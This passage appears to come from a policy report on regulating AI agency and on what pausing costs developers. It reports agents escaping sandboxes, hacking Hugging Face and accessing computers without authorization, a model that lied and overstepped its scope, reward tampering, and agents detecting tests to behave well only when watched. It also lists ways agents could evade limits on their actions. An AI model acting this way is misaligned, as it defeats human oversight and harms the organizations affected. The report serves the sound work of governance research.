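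LawZero has claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is reasonable within its framework, because both improve as the predictor approaches the posterior. But the predictor might still be less accurate than a leading language model trained at the same cost. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could in principle match an ordinary model with the same data and computing power, because contextualization keeps all the information in the original text, but they have not tested this.

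### Experiments and resources

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI of any size. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues say work on each component is under way at increasing scales.

In the closest published experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a passage, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. They either blanked out some of the activity or added random noise. They tested existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to recognize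 when it is being trained. That would be worrying in a system that behaved well only during training. The experiment provides evidence about the problem Scientist AI is supposed to solve, but does not show whether the solution works.

LawZero also has little money compared with leading AI companies, which spend billions of dollars a year. According to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*, it started with nearly $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By early 2026 it had raised over $35 million and received donated computing power.

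LawZero's funding may be enough to test contextualization and build guardrails from existing models, but it is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, which the full proposal requires. LawZero would need a government or a large developer to pay for that training to find out whether a predictor without goals can compete with the best systems.

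## How could regulators limit long-horizon autonomy?

Unlike the earlier proposals, a law could bind every developer, but it must define what it forbids clearly enough for officials to detect violations. Autonomy is hard to define that clearly, and researchers disagree about whether to limit how developers train agents, how long agents act alone, or what they can access.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

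Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues (2024) made the strictest proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. A program that planned a firm's purchases to maximize the firm's profit over five years would qualify, but one that found today's cheapest supplier would not. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a long optimization horizon.

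An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to stop its developers from withholding that reward. Cohen and colleagues think the same incentive applies to long-term planners in general. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen accepted that some such agents would be harmless or even "magnificent". But he objects that nobody knows how to build a harmless one on purpose, and he would relax the ban once somebody knew how.

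Cohen also thinks testing cannot solve the problem. If testers give an agent a real chance to escape human control, it may escape. If the chance is fake, a capable agent may realize this and behave well until its release. He expects tests with fake chances to work on weaker agents, perhaps for years, and then to fail on the first agent that can tell the chance is fake.

Some invented numbers show how little a passed test might prove. Suppose 10% of capable agents would try to escape, and such an agent recognizes 95% of fake tests. It passes when it recognizes the test and fails when it doesn't, while harmless agents always pass. The chance that an agent which has passed would try to escape is then

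(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5%

The test has barely reduced the original 10%. If the agent recognized only 20% of tests, a pass would reduce the figure to about 2%. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that are good at recognizing tests. Failed tests are still as useful as ever, because an agent that tries to escape from a fake environment has revealed a real problem.

Besides the ban, Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments require reporting, control production, and restrict the resources needed to build these agents. In the interview, Cohen said that officials could list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate what resources and training would produce them. He said training compute, the number of calculations used in training, could serve as a crude measure. He was unsure where the line should be, and mentioned figures from 10 to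 the power of "20 something" to "30 something". A government could restrict hardware exports or negotiate treaties to stop other countries from building these agents.

Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he thinks they would not pursue radically superhuman ends, however well they imitated. Bengio and colleagues later argued that imitation can also produce harmful goals. The exemption would probably cover few leading models. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating text, but DeepSeek-R1 and similar models have since gained much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning.

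Cohen admits that the ban would also stop some harmless systems. He thinks better research could reduce how many it stops, but that it is too risky for governments to wait for that research.

### Counting unsupervised actions

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, wants regulators to look at what an agent does instead of how its developer built it. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), he accepts that training compute is a fairly good guide to what most existing language models can do. It is also easy to estimate:

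training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of text

For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. But an agent can become more capable by computing for longer after training, for instance by searching through many possible plans. Osogami considered limiting that computation too, but thought it would be hard to measure because agents can share the work or save results and reuse them.

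His alternative is to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions if experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions has very low risk. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or operating a machine, and not each word of the agent's private reasoning.

For example, if there is good evidence that 19 actions in a row are very low risk, the limit becomes 20. This assumes that the twentieth action adds only a little risk, so sequences of 20 are still low risk. The limit can rise to 21 only after new evidence shows that sequences of 20 are also very low risk. A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions its agent can take, the proposed limit, and the evidence from shorter sequences.

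Osogami intends to slow the growth of autonomy, but the simplest version of the proposal might slow it too much. If regulators raised the limit by one at a time and each increase took a month to justify, going from 20 to 1,000 would take almost 82 years. Raising the limit by 10% a month would take three and a half years, but each increase would rest on a weaker inference.

The inference has weaknesses even when the limit rises by only one action. An agent with 50 permitted actions can combine them into about 2 × 10³² different 19-action sequences, so experience can cover only a tiny share of them. Harm may also require a minimum number of actions. In Camera Dropbox, the agent gained nothing by blocking the camera unless it had time to push in both boxes. If the shortest dangerous plan took 40 actions, experience with 39-action sequences could show no harm, and the regulator would then allow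 a fortieth action.

A more capable agent will also choose its 20 actions better, so evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. Osogami wants the rule to apply regardless of how developers build their agents, but regulators should ask for new evidence with each major model. That evidence could still mislead them because, as Osogami warns, an agent might behave well until a certain date or until its supervisors stop paying attention. Cohen makes this objection to testing, and it also applies to the records the limit would depend on.

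The limit on actions is more robust than the method of raising it. An agent that stops after 20 actions cannot carry out a plan that needs 200, whatever its goal and however well it hides that goal. But this protection depends on each action being small. Osogami assumes designers can identify and exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, but one action could be running a program that contains thousands of commands.

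### When short sessions share a memory

If a limit on actions applies to each session separately, an agent can exceed it by passing notes between sessions. Suppose the limit is 20 actions and a job needs 1,000. The agent saves its notes after 20 actions and stops, then a new session reads them and continues. Fifty sessions can finish the job this way without any of them breaking the rule.

Software designers already want agents to work in roughly this way. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) considers jobs that last much longer than a single session or the interval between checks by the person in charge. It treats the end of a session as an engineering problem because the agent needs to preserve its progress. Osogami's rule would therefore do little if it limited only individual sessions. It would have to limit the number of actions between human checks, even across sessions.

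When one agent passes results to another, Osogami would combine their actions in a single graph and limit its total size. This suggests treating the 50 sessions as one graph of 1,000 actions, since a saved note passes results from one session to the next. Finding all the links would be difficult, because an agent might leave useful information in a shared document or in the code it is editing, and a later session might use it without any record of the connection. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

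Even a perfect count of actions would not guarantee real supervision. A job of 1,000 actions with a limit of 20 needs about 50 checks, and a hurried employee could click "continue" each time without reading anything. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) share Branwen's worry that people will stop thinking about what they approve. A limit on unsupervised actions therefore also needs a standard for supervision, such as a minimum time for each check or a requirement that the reviewer explain the decision.

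### Levels of autonomy

Regulators could also rank agents by how much control people give up to them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five such levels.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each path works |
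| Tool call | How to use a function, including its inputs | Which functions the program runs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and for how long | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level, which they define as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. At the other levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around the block.

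They reached this view by collecting claims about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports. They then asked how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. More autonomy brought some benefits, such as more help for users, but increased the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit that required full autonomy. The analysis gives good reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy but doesn't measure how much more.

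Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why people should keep some control with an incident in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example supports human control over decisions that could start a war, but it is less relevant to an agent that repairs websites.

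Coding agents make this level hard to use in a law. They routinely write and run new code, as the last row of the table describes, but often inside a restricted environment, which may count as a predefined constraint. Whether a ban covered them would depend on how strict the environment had to be to count as one. The levels also do not measure how long an agent works alone, so a multi-step agent might run for a month while a fully autonomous one might write and run a single short program.

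Other researchers define autonomy differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A coding agent that repairs a shop's checkout page while the owner watches could be fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, but not under Adewumi and colleagues', because the owner chose the goal. Feng and colleagues would rank the agent one level lower if the owner had to approve its changes.

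Feng and colleagues' scale may be the most practical for a regulator, because it describes an arrangement that a firm can choose and an inspector can check. They suggest certificates stating the level of autonomy at which an agent operates. *Defining AI Agents* adds that evaluators should measure how much user involvement an agent asks for, as well as its capability. But an agent may ask for help less often in real use than in a test, particularly if its owner has told it not to ask.

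### What can officials observe?

A rule works only if somebody can see whether a firm is following it. The table compares five things a regulator could limit.

| Limit on | Who can observe it | How a firm or agent could evade it | Useful systems it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and the data centre's owner | Train more efficiently, or let a smaller model think for longer | Large models that only make predictions |
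| Training objective | The developer, or an inspector with access to its code and records | Score supposedly approved steps by whether they lead to success | Models that learn mathematics from checked answers |
| Episode length | The developer, or an inspector with the same access | Reward short episodes for setting up later ones | Robots that learn tasks with delayed results |
| Unsupervised actions | Whoever runs the scaffold and keeps its records | Put many commands in one program, restart the count, or approve without reading | Coding agents and software that guards networks |
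| Permissions | Whoever controls the accounts and machines the agent uses | Borrow another agent's access, or persuade a person to act | Agents that make payments or operate equipment |

Training compute is the easiest quantity for regulators to verify, because large training runs need a lot of equipment that outsiders can notice. But it measures capability more than agency. A full-size version of Scientist AI could exceed a compute threshold meant to limit long-term planners, while an efficient planner might stay below it.

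Limiting training objectives or episode length comes closest to weakening selection. To check compliance, inspectors would need to read a developer's code and understand where the rewards come from. Cohen's proposed "boxed myopic AI" would make an episode's limits physical. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and optimizes only for rewards within the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so influencing the outside world would not increase the agent's reward. An inspector could check the door and the switch that ends the episode, but would still have to check that training did not reward effects after the episode. Cohen concedes that such an agent could not interact quickly with the rest of the economy.

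Limits on unsupervised actions are hard to enforce because anyone who runs an agent's scaffold can alter the records of its actions. If that person also has a copy of the model, nobody else may know how many actions the agent took.

Regulators could instead limit what an agent is permitted to change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes how independently an agent works from what it can alter, and considers high autonomy acceptable even under strict rules if the agent can only read external sources. Such an agent could spend a month studying medical records without being able to change them. This reduces the damage an agent can do directly, but developers still have an incentive to make agents better at pursuing goals over long periods. The agent's final report could also mislead whoever reads it, which was Yudkowsky's worry about tool AI.

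Usually no single firm has all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which one firm trains a model, another adapts it for a particular job, and a third uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The firm using the model knows the job but may never learn of those weaknesses, so an inspector who visits only one firm in the chain will probably miss something.

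### Measuring agency inside a model

Advocates of regulation worry about how persistently a system pursues its own course, and every limit in the table is a proxy for that. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring it directly. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks.

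They would train simple detectors, called probes, to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to each part. They would then adjust the activity h at selected points in the model:

h → h + αv

Here v is the direction that corresponds to a trait such as persistence, and α is how far to move along it. A negative α should make the model less persistent. A regulator could then set different limits for different industries, ban agents that score above some maximum, or require insurance that costs more for agents with high scores. Boddy and Joseph point out that car insurers pushed for airbags in a similar way.

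Measuring a model's internal activity could partly answer the objection to testing, because this activity might be harder for an agent to disguise than its behaviour. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the method on agency. They rely on earlier work that found and altered a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Persistence may not correspond to a single direction in the model's internal activity, and reducing persistence could make a model give up on ordinary work. Anyone with a copy of the model could reverse the adjustment as easily as the developer made it.

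### The law in October 2026

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents but covers them under its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which classifies it as a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 exceeds that threshold.

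The European Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's *Recital 111* lists a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use among these criteria. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model because it worked well as an independent agent.

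Designation brings duties to assess and manage risks, including those from autonomous use, but does not limit how long an agent may work. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in border control, without limiting how many actions they may take between checks. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for sensitive uses such as law enforcement, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

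In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also relied heavily on training compute, and President Trump later repealed it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI systems capable of causing mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen observed that the bill was hardly about loss of control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

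None of these measures limits the objectives that developers may use in training or the number of actions an agent may take alone. The EU bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, but its other rules and California's mostly require firms to assess risks, keep records, disclose information and provide oversight. These requirements might discourage a firm from releasing a highly autonomous agent by making release more expensive, but a firm that meets them can still train a long-term planner.

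### Regulating uses instead of agency

Lawmakers could avoid defining agency by regulating what people do with AI. An agent that renames photographs in 1,000 unsupervised actions is less dangerous than one that empties a pension fund in three. A bank's regulator already understands lending and can hold a person, a simple program or an agent to the same standard. Such a rule wouldn't become outdated when developers changed how they train models, and a firm couldn't escape it by splitting a job into short sessions.

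Much of the EU's AI Act works this way, placing strict requirements on sensitive uses and leaving most others alone. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Regulators often test physical machines before anyone can use them. For instance, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for self-driving vehicles.

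This approach works less well for general-purpose agents. Reed and colleagues say rules for an activity usually assume the firm's staff can foresee and control its risks. But an agent chooses how to pursue the goal its user sets. If a bank told an agent to reduce unpaid loans, the agent might start refusing customers for reasons nobody at the bank had considered or could later reconstruct. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank mainly responsible, but give developers and other suppliers duties that match what they know and can control. They also think regulators will have to act earlier, because supervision after the event becomes ineffective when agents act unpredictably.

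Their changes would make use-based regulation better at preventing accidents and unfair decisions. They would help less against an agent that pursues a goal of its own, because it may act outside its approved use or cause harm before it has one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities, before any customer had used the agents. Preventing such harm requires rules for developers as well as users. Regulators could still adjust limits on autonomy to the stakes. Osogami, for example, proposes separate limits for agents that control physical devices and agents that mainly produce text or images.

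## What does a developer lose by holding back?

How strict a limit a firm will accept, or a government will impose, depends largely on what the developer would lose. A developer that restricts its agents can lose in three ways. Its systems may become less capable, because training no longer rewards useful plans that an overseer can't follow. Work may take longer, because people have to approve steps. And customers may leave for a rival without these limits. A rule that binds every firm mainly protects against losing customers, because even a developer with no rivals would still face the lost capability and the delays.

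There is only limited evidence about how much capability a developer loses by holding back. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance in exchange for readable reasoning. Heath's MONA agent with learned approval rarely finished its task, but it had received very little training. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison on long tasks.

### The price of waiting for approval

Delays are easier to estimate. In an invented example, an agent's job takes 100 steps of one minute each, and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to respond to each request for approval, then half a minute to read each step. If the agent stops every 10 steps, it makes 10 requests that take 20 minutes each, and the job takes 300 minutes. If it stops every 50 steps, it makes two requests that take 40 minutes each, and the job takes 180 minutes. The reviewer reads for 50 minutes in both cases, so the extra two hours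 are all spent waiting for the reviewer to respond.

More frequent checks also catch mistakes earlier. Suppose that after any mistake the agent has to redo everything since the last check, and that the reviewer always notices. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step and k is the number of steps between checks, then

expected time = time without mistakes / (1 − e)^k

| Checks | No mistakes | One mistake per 1,000 steps | One mistake per 100 steps |
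|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 300 minutes | 303 minutes | 332 minutes |
| Every 50 steps | 180 minutes | 189 minutes | 298 minutes |
| Only at the end | 165 minutes | 182 minutes | 451 minutes |

Checking only at the end is the slowest way to check an error-prone agent's work, but the fastest way to check a reliable agent's. Dropping the checks altogether would cut the reliable agent's job to 100 minutes. Firms therefore have more reason to remove human approval as agents improve. Branwen's point that approval holds back a faster machine more adds to this incentive.

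A firm could keep the checks and shorten the wait. If reviewers responded in one minute, the job would take 160 minutes with a check every 10 steps and 152 minutes with a check every 50. The main cost would then be the wages of reviewers on standby.

Developers have started to automate some of this work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A developer with a fixed supply of computers could therefore do about 83% as much work as it could without monitoring.

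Automated checks also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may wrongly pause or stop tasks, including long-running agent tasks. Some users can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. These monitors look for unauthorized behaviour and don't judge whether each step is a sound way to do the job, so they are narrower and less demanding than the overseer that process-based training requires.

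### What long autonomous work is worth

METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute suggest that such horizons have been doubling about every four months.

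These figures measure what models can do alone, not what they would lose under supervision. A model that finishes a 10-hour task without help might finish it just as often if someone checked its work every hour. To measure the effect of a limit, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without approvals and compare success rates and total time.

Developers expect long autonomous work to sell. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to improve most on its predecessor in handling tasks without human help. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. That total includes ordinary chatbots, so it is only an upper bound on what its customers pay for agents.

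The effect on developers' own research may matter even more to them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, a developer that restricted its internal agents would not only sell a less convenient product but also build its next model more slowly, which could turn a temporary setback into a lasting one.

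Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, gives a reason to expect less from training on long tasks. When a model learns to predict text, it gets feedback on every word or part of a word. In outcome-based RL, it may work for hours and learn only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, that result carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. For an attempt that runs to 10,000 pieces of text, the model gets at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per piece. For an attempt of a million pieces, it gets at most one millionth. The computing cost rises with the length of the attempt while the information does not, so each bit becomes more expensive as tasks get longer.

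The argument is sound but incomplete, because a small amount of information can be very useful. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, became far better at competition mathematics by learning from little more than whether its answers were right. A model may also learn habits on short tasks, such as checking its work, that help on long ones.

If Ord is right, developers would lose less than they fear by giving up outcome rewards on very long tasks. An overseer who marks each of 100 steps as good or bad can supply up to 100 bits of information, compared with one bit for the final result. Process-based training should therefore become more attractive as tasks get longer if the marks are accurate and cheap, but so far they have usually been inaccurate and expensive.

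### Does competition favour self-interested AI?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the market would reward autonomy and also select for AI that acts in its own interest, even if nobody wanted such AI. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and spread, and that later generations inherit them. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three conditions, because there are many of them, some are more successful than others, and developers copy the successful ones.

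Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more. Other firms may copy the second firm or lose business to it. Hendrycks calls such an agent selfish because it spreads at other people's expense, whether or not it has any intentions.

A small advantage is enough to overtake a rival if it persists. Suppose the less scrupulous agent starts with 1% of the market, and the ratio of its share to its rival's grows by 5% with each generation of products. After 100 generations, it would have about 57% of the market.

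Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development meets the minimum definition of natural selection but differs from biological evolution in the ways that matter. In nature, most changes are small and unplanned, and animals inherit traits only from their parents. AI engineers copy ideas from competitors, redesign systems in large leaps, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which people decide which animals breed and often choose the docile ones. Breeders in fierce competition will still produce tame animals if customers want them.

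In the example, suppose that buyers or regulators reject enough of the less scrupulous agents to cut their relative share by 10% in each generation. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation, so these agents gradually disappear. Competition is as intense as before, but it now favors the more scrupulous agents.

Domestication is the better description of AI development in 2026, since developers still choose which versions to train further and which to sell. But developers, like breeders, can select only for traits they notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. If a developer can't tell obedience from a convincing imitation, choosing the system that looks most obedient may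 favour the imitation.

The reply also barely addresses coherent agency. A shepherd wants a dog that obeys and keeps working until every sheep is in the pen. Buyers may likewise prefer agents that are docile towards them and very persistent about their tasks. Boudry and Friederich show that competition need not select for selfishness, but it could still select strongly for consistent pursuit of the goals customers set. They also accept that AI systems able to reproduce without human supervision would be a grave danger, because nobody would then be breeding them.

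### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Leading developers held back several times in 2026, which offers some real evidence about cost.

| Restriction | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the Astra model had critical hacking abilities | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
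| Anthropic, August | Claude models' unauthorized access to real computers during tests | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed on August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak results on staying within its authorization and reporting its work | A release planned for October | Permanently, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
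| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

These measures were meant to contain models, improve security and make models respect their instructions, not to make any system less coherent. When the work resumed, developers went on training models to complete long tasks. The pauses are therefore evidence of what a developer loses by delaying, but only indirect evidence of what it would lose by weakening selection.

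OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards in August had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, product work, most deployment and most research continued during the pause. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after restarting the largest one.

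Some of the delay may have improved the product. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks honestly. OpenAI ran these tests itself and attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the pause can explain at most part of it. Still, customers have reason to pay for an agent that stays within its instructions.

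The September pause was shorter but covered more of OpenAI's frontier work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training after barring internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that some agents escaped and reached the live internet, which led to repairs. OpenAI may lose more from the ban on internet access than from the 11-day pause if the ban makes it harder to train on realistic tasks, but it has not published an estimate.

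OpenAI's loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was more visible, since it gave up a finished product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model would have. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the replacement beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. If those figures hold up, the cancellation did not put OpenAI behind its main rival.

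Anthropic's RL pause is harder to assess. A blog post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, suggests that it probably set the company back much more than its pause in hacking tests did. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the same time, but according to the post, that model had probably finished training well before. Any setback would then appear in later models, after most people had stopped looking for it.

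Anthropic had made larger sacrifices before the summer's incidents. In April, it stopped all changes to its main RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

The November delay is the longest in the table and the only one not prompted by an incident. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted stronger safeguards before training its next generation of models. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up some of the lost time. Investors did not seem alarmed, and the more detailed Chinese version of the article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors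 welcomed the delay, because a stockbroker began recommending the shares that day and they also joined a major index. The article adds that if the delay continued beyond January, its effects might not appear until the second half of 2027.

A rough calculation puts these lengths in proportion. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 120 days, a developer that stopped completely for t days while its rivals continued would fall behind by a factor of

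2^(t / 120)

If a developer stopped for 11 days, its rivals' horizon would end up about 7% longer than its own. After a six-week stop it would be about 27% longer, and after a year about eight times as long. The real delays set developers back less than this, because other research continued. A permanent limit on autonomy could set a developer back more, because it would apply to every later model.

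### Two cases closer to coherence

In July 2026, OpenAI restricted a model trained for long-running tasks because of its persistence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model, in limited internal use, could solve hard, open-ended problems, but its persistence gave it more chances to take actions nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed, then used what it had learned to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. It was trying to keep the persistence and remove the harm, as one would expect given the commercial value of long autonomous work.

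To test what happens when training rewards the wrong kind of persistence, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic concluded that heavy reward hacking during training can lead a model to carry out a long series of harmful actions to complete a task.

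A developer can weaken selection by repairing or removing faulty training environments, and it loses less this way than by giving up outcome rewards. Training stops rewarding persistence in cheating but still rewards persistence in honest work. The main burden is inspection, and Anthropic admits that by spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Repairs would not help against a model that pursued a harmful goal without ever cheating in training.

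### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that the new policy sets public safety goals and requires a risk report every three to six months. The goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing one would "reflect poorly" on it.

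Six months later the company paused some of its RL training anyway. The two decisions are compatible. A firm that chooses its own pause can keep it short and narrow, and can end it when a rival gets too close. But if it promises in advance to stop for as long as safety requires, it can't know how much it will lose. Developers seem willing to pause alone on their own terms, at least after an embarrassing incident, but reluctant to make an open-ended promise.

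Market pressure affected even the short pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its August pause while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek.

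### When every firm pays

A restriction that would ruin a firm acting alone may cost it little if its rivals adopt it too. The table shows one firm's result in an invented market with one identical rival. If neither firm restricts its agents, accidents cost each 6.

| | Rival restricts its agents | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restricts its agents | −2 | −12 |
| Firm does not | +3 | −6 |

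The firm does better without the restriction whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore leave their agents unrestricted and lose 6 each, although they would lose only 2 each if both accepted the restriction. A fine of 7 for unrestricted agents would lower the bottom row to −4 and −13. Each firm would then do better to comply, and would have to trust only the inspector, not its rival.

In a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies made a similar argument. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing AI development deliberately. They don't ask for a slowdown now, which probably helped them collect so many signatures.

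Their employers soon went further. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, even if it meant less growth. But agreeing in principle doesn't bind a laboratory to slow down, and in the second part of his essay in November, Amodei said that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

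Amodei proposed that US law should require companies to assess risks before training a model and to let government or licensed auditors test it. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. At first, developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. The law would restrict the most capable models too, either by capping computing power or by requiring suitable safeguards at each level of capability. Amodei prefers requiring safeguards, according to UA.News.

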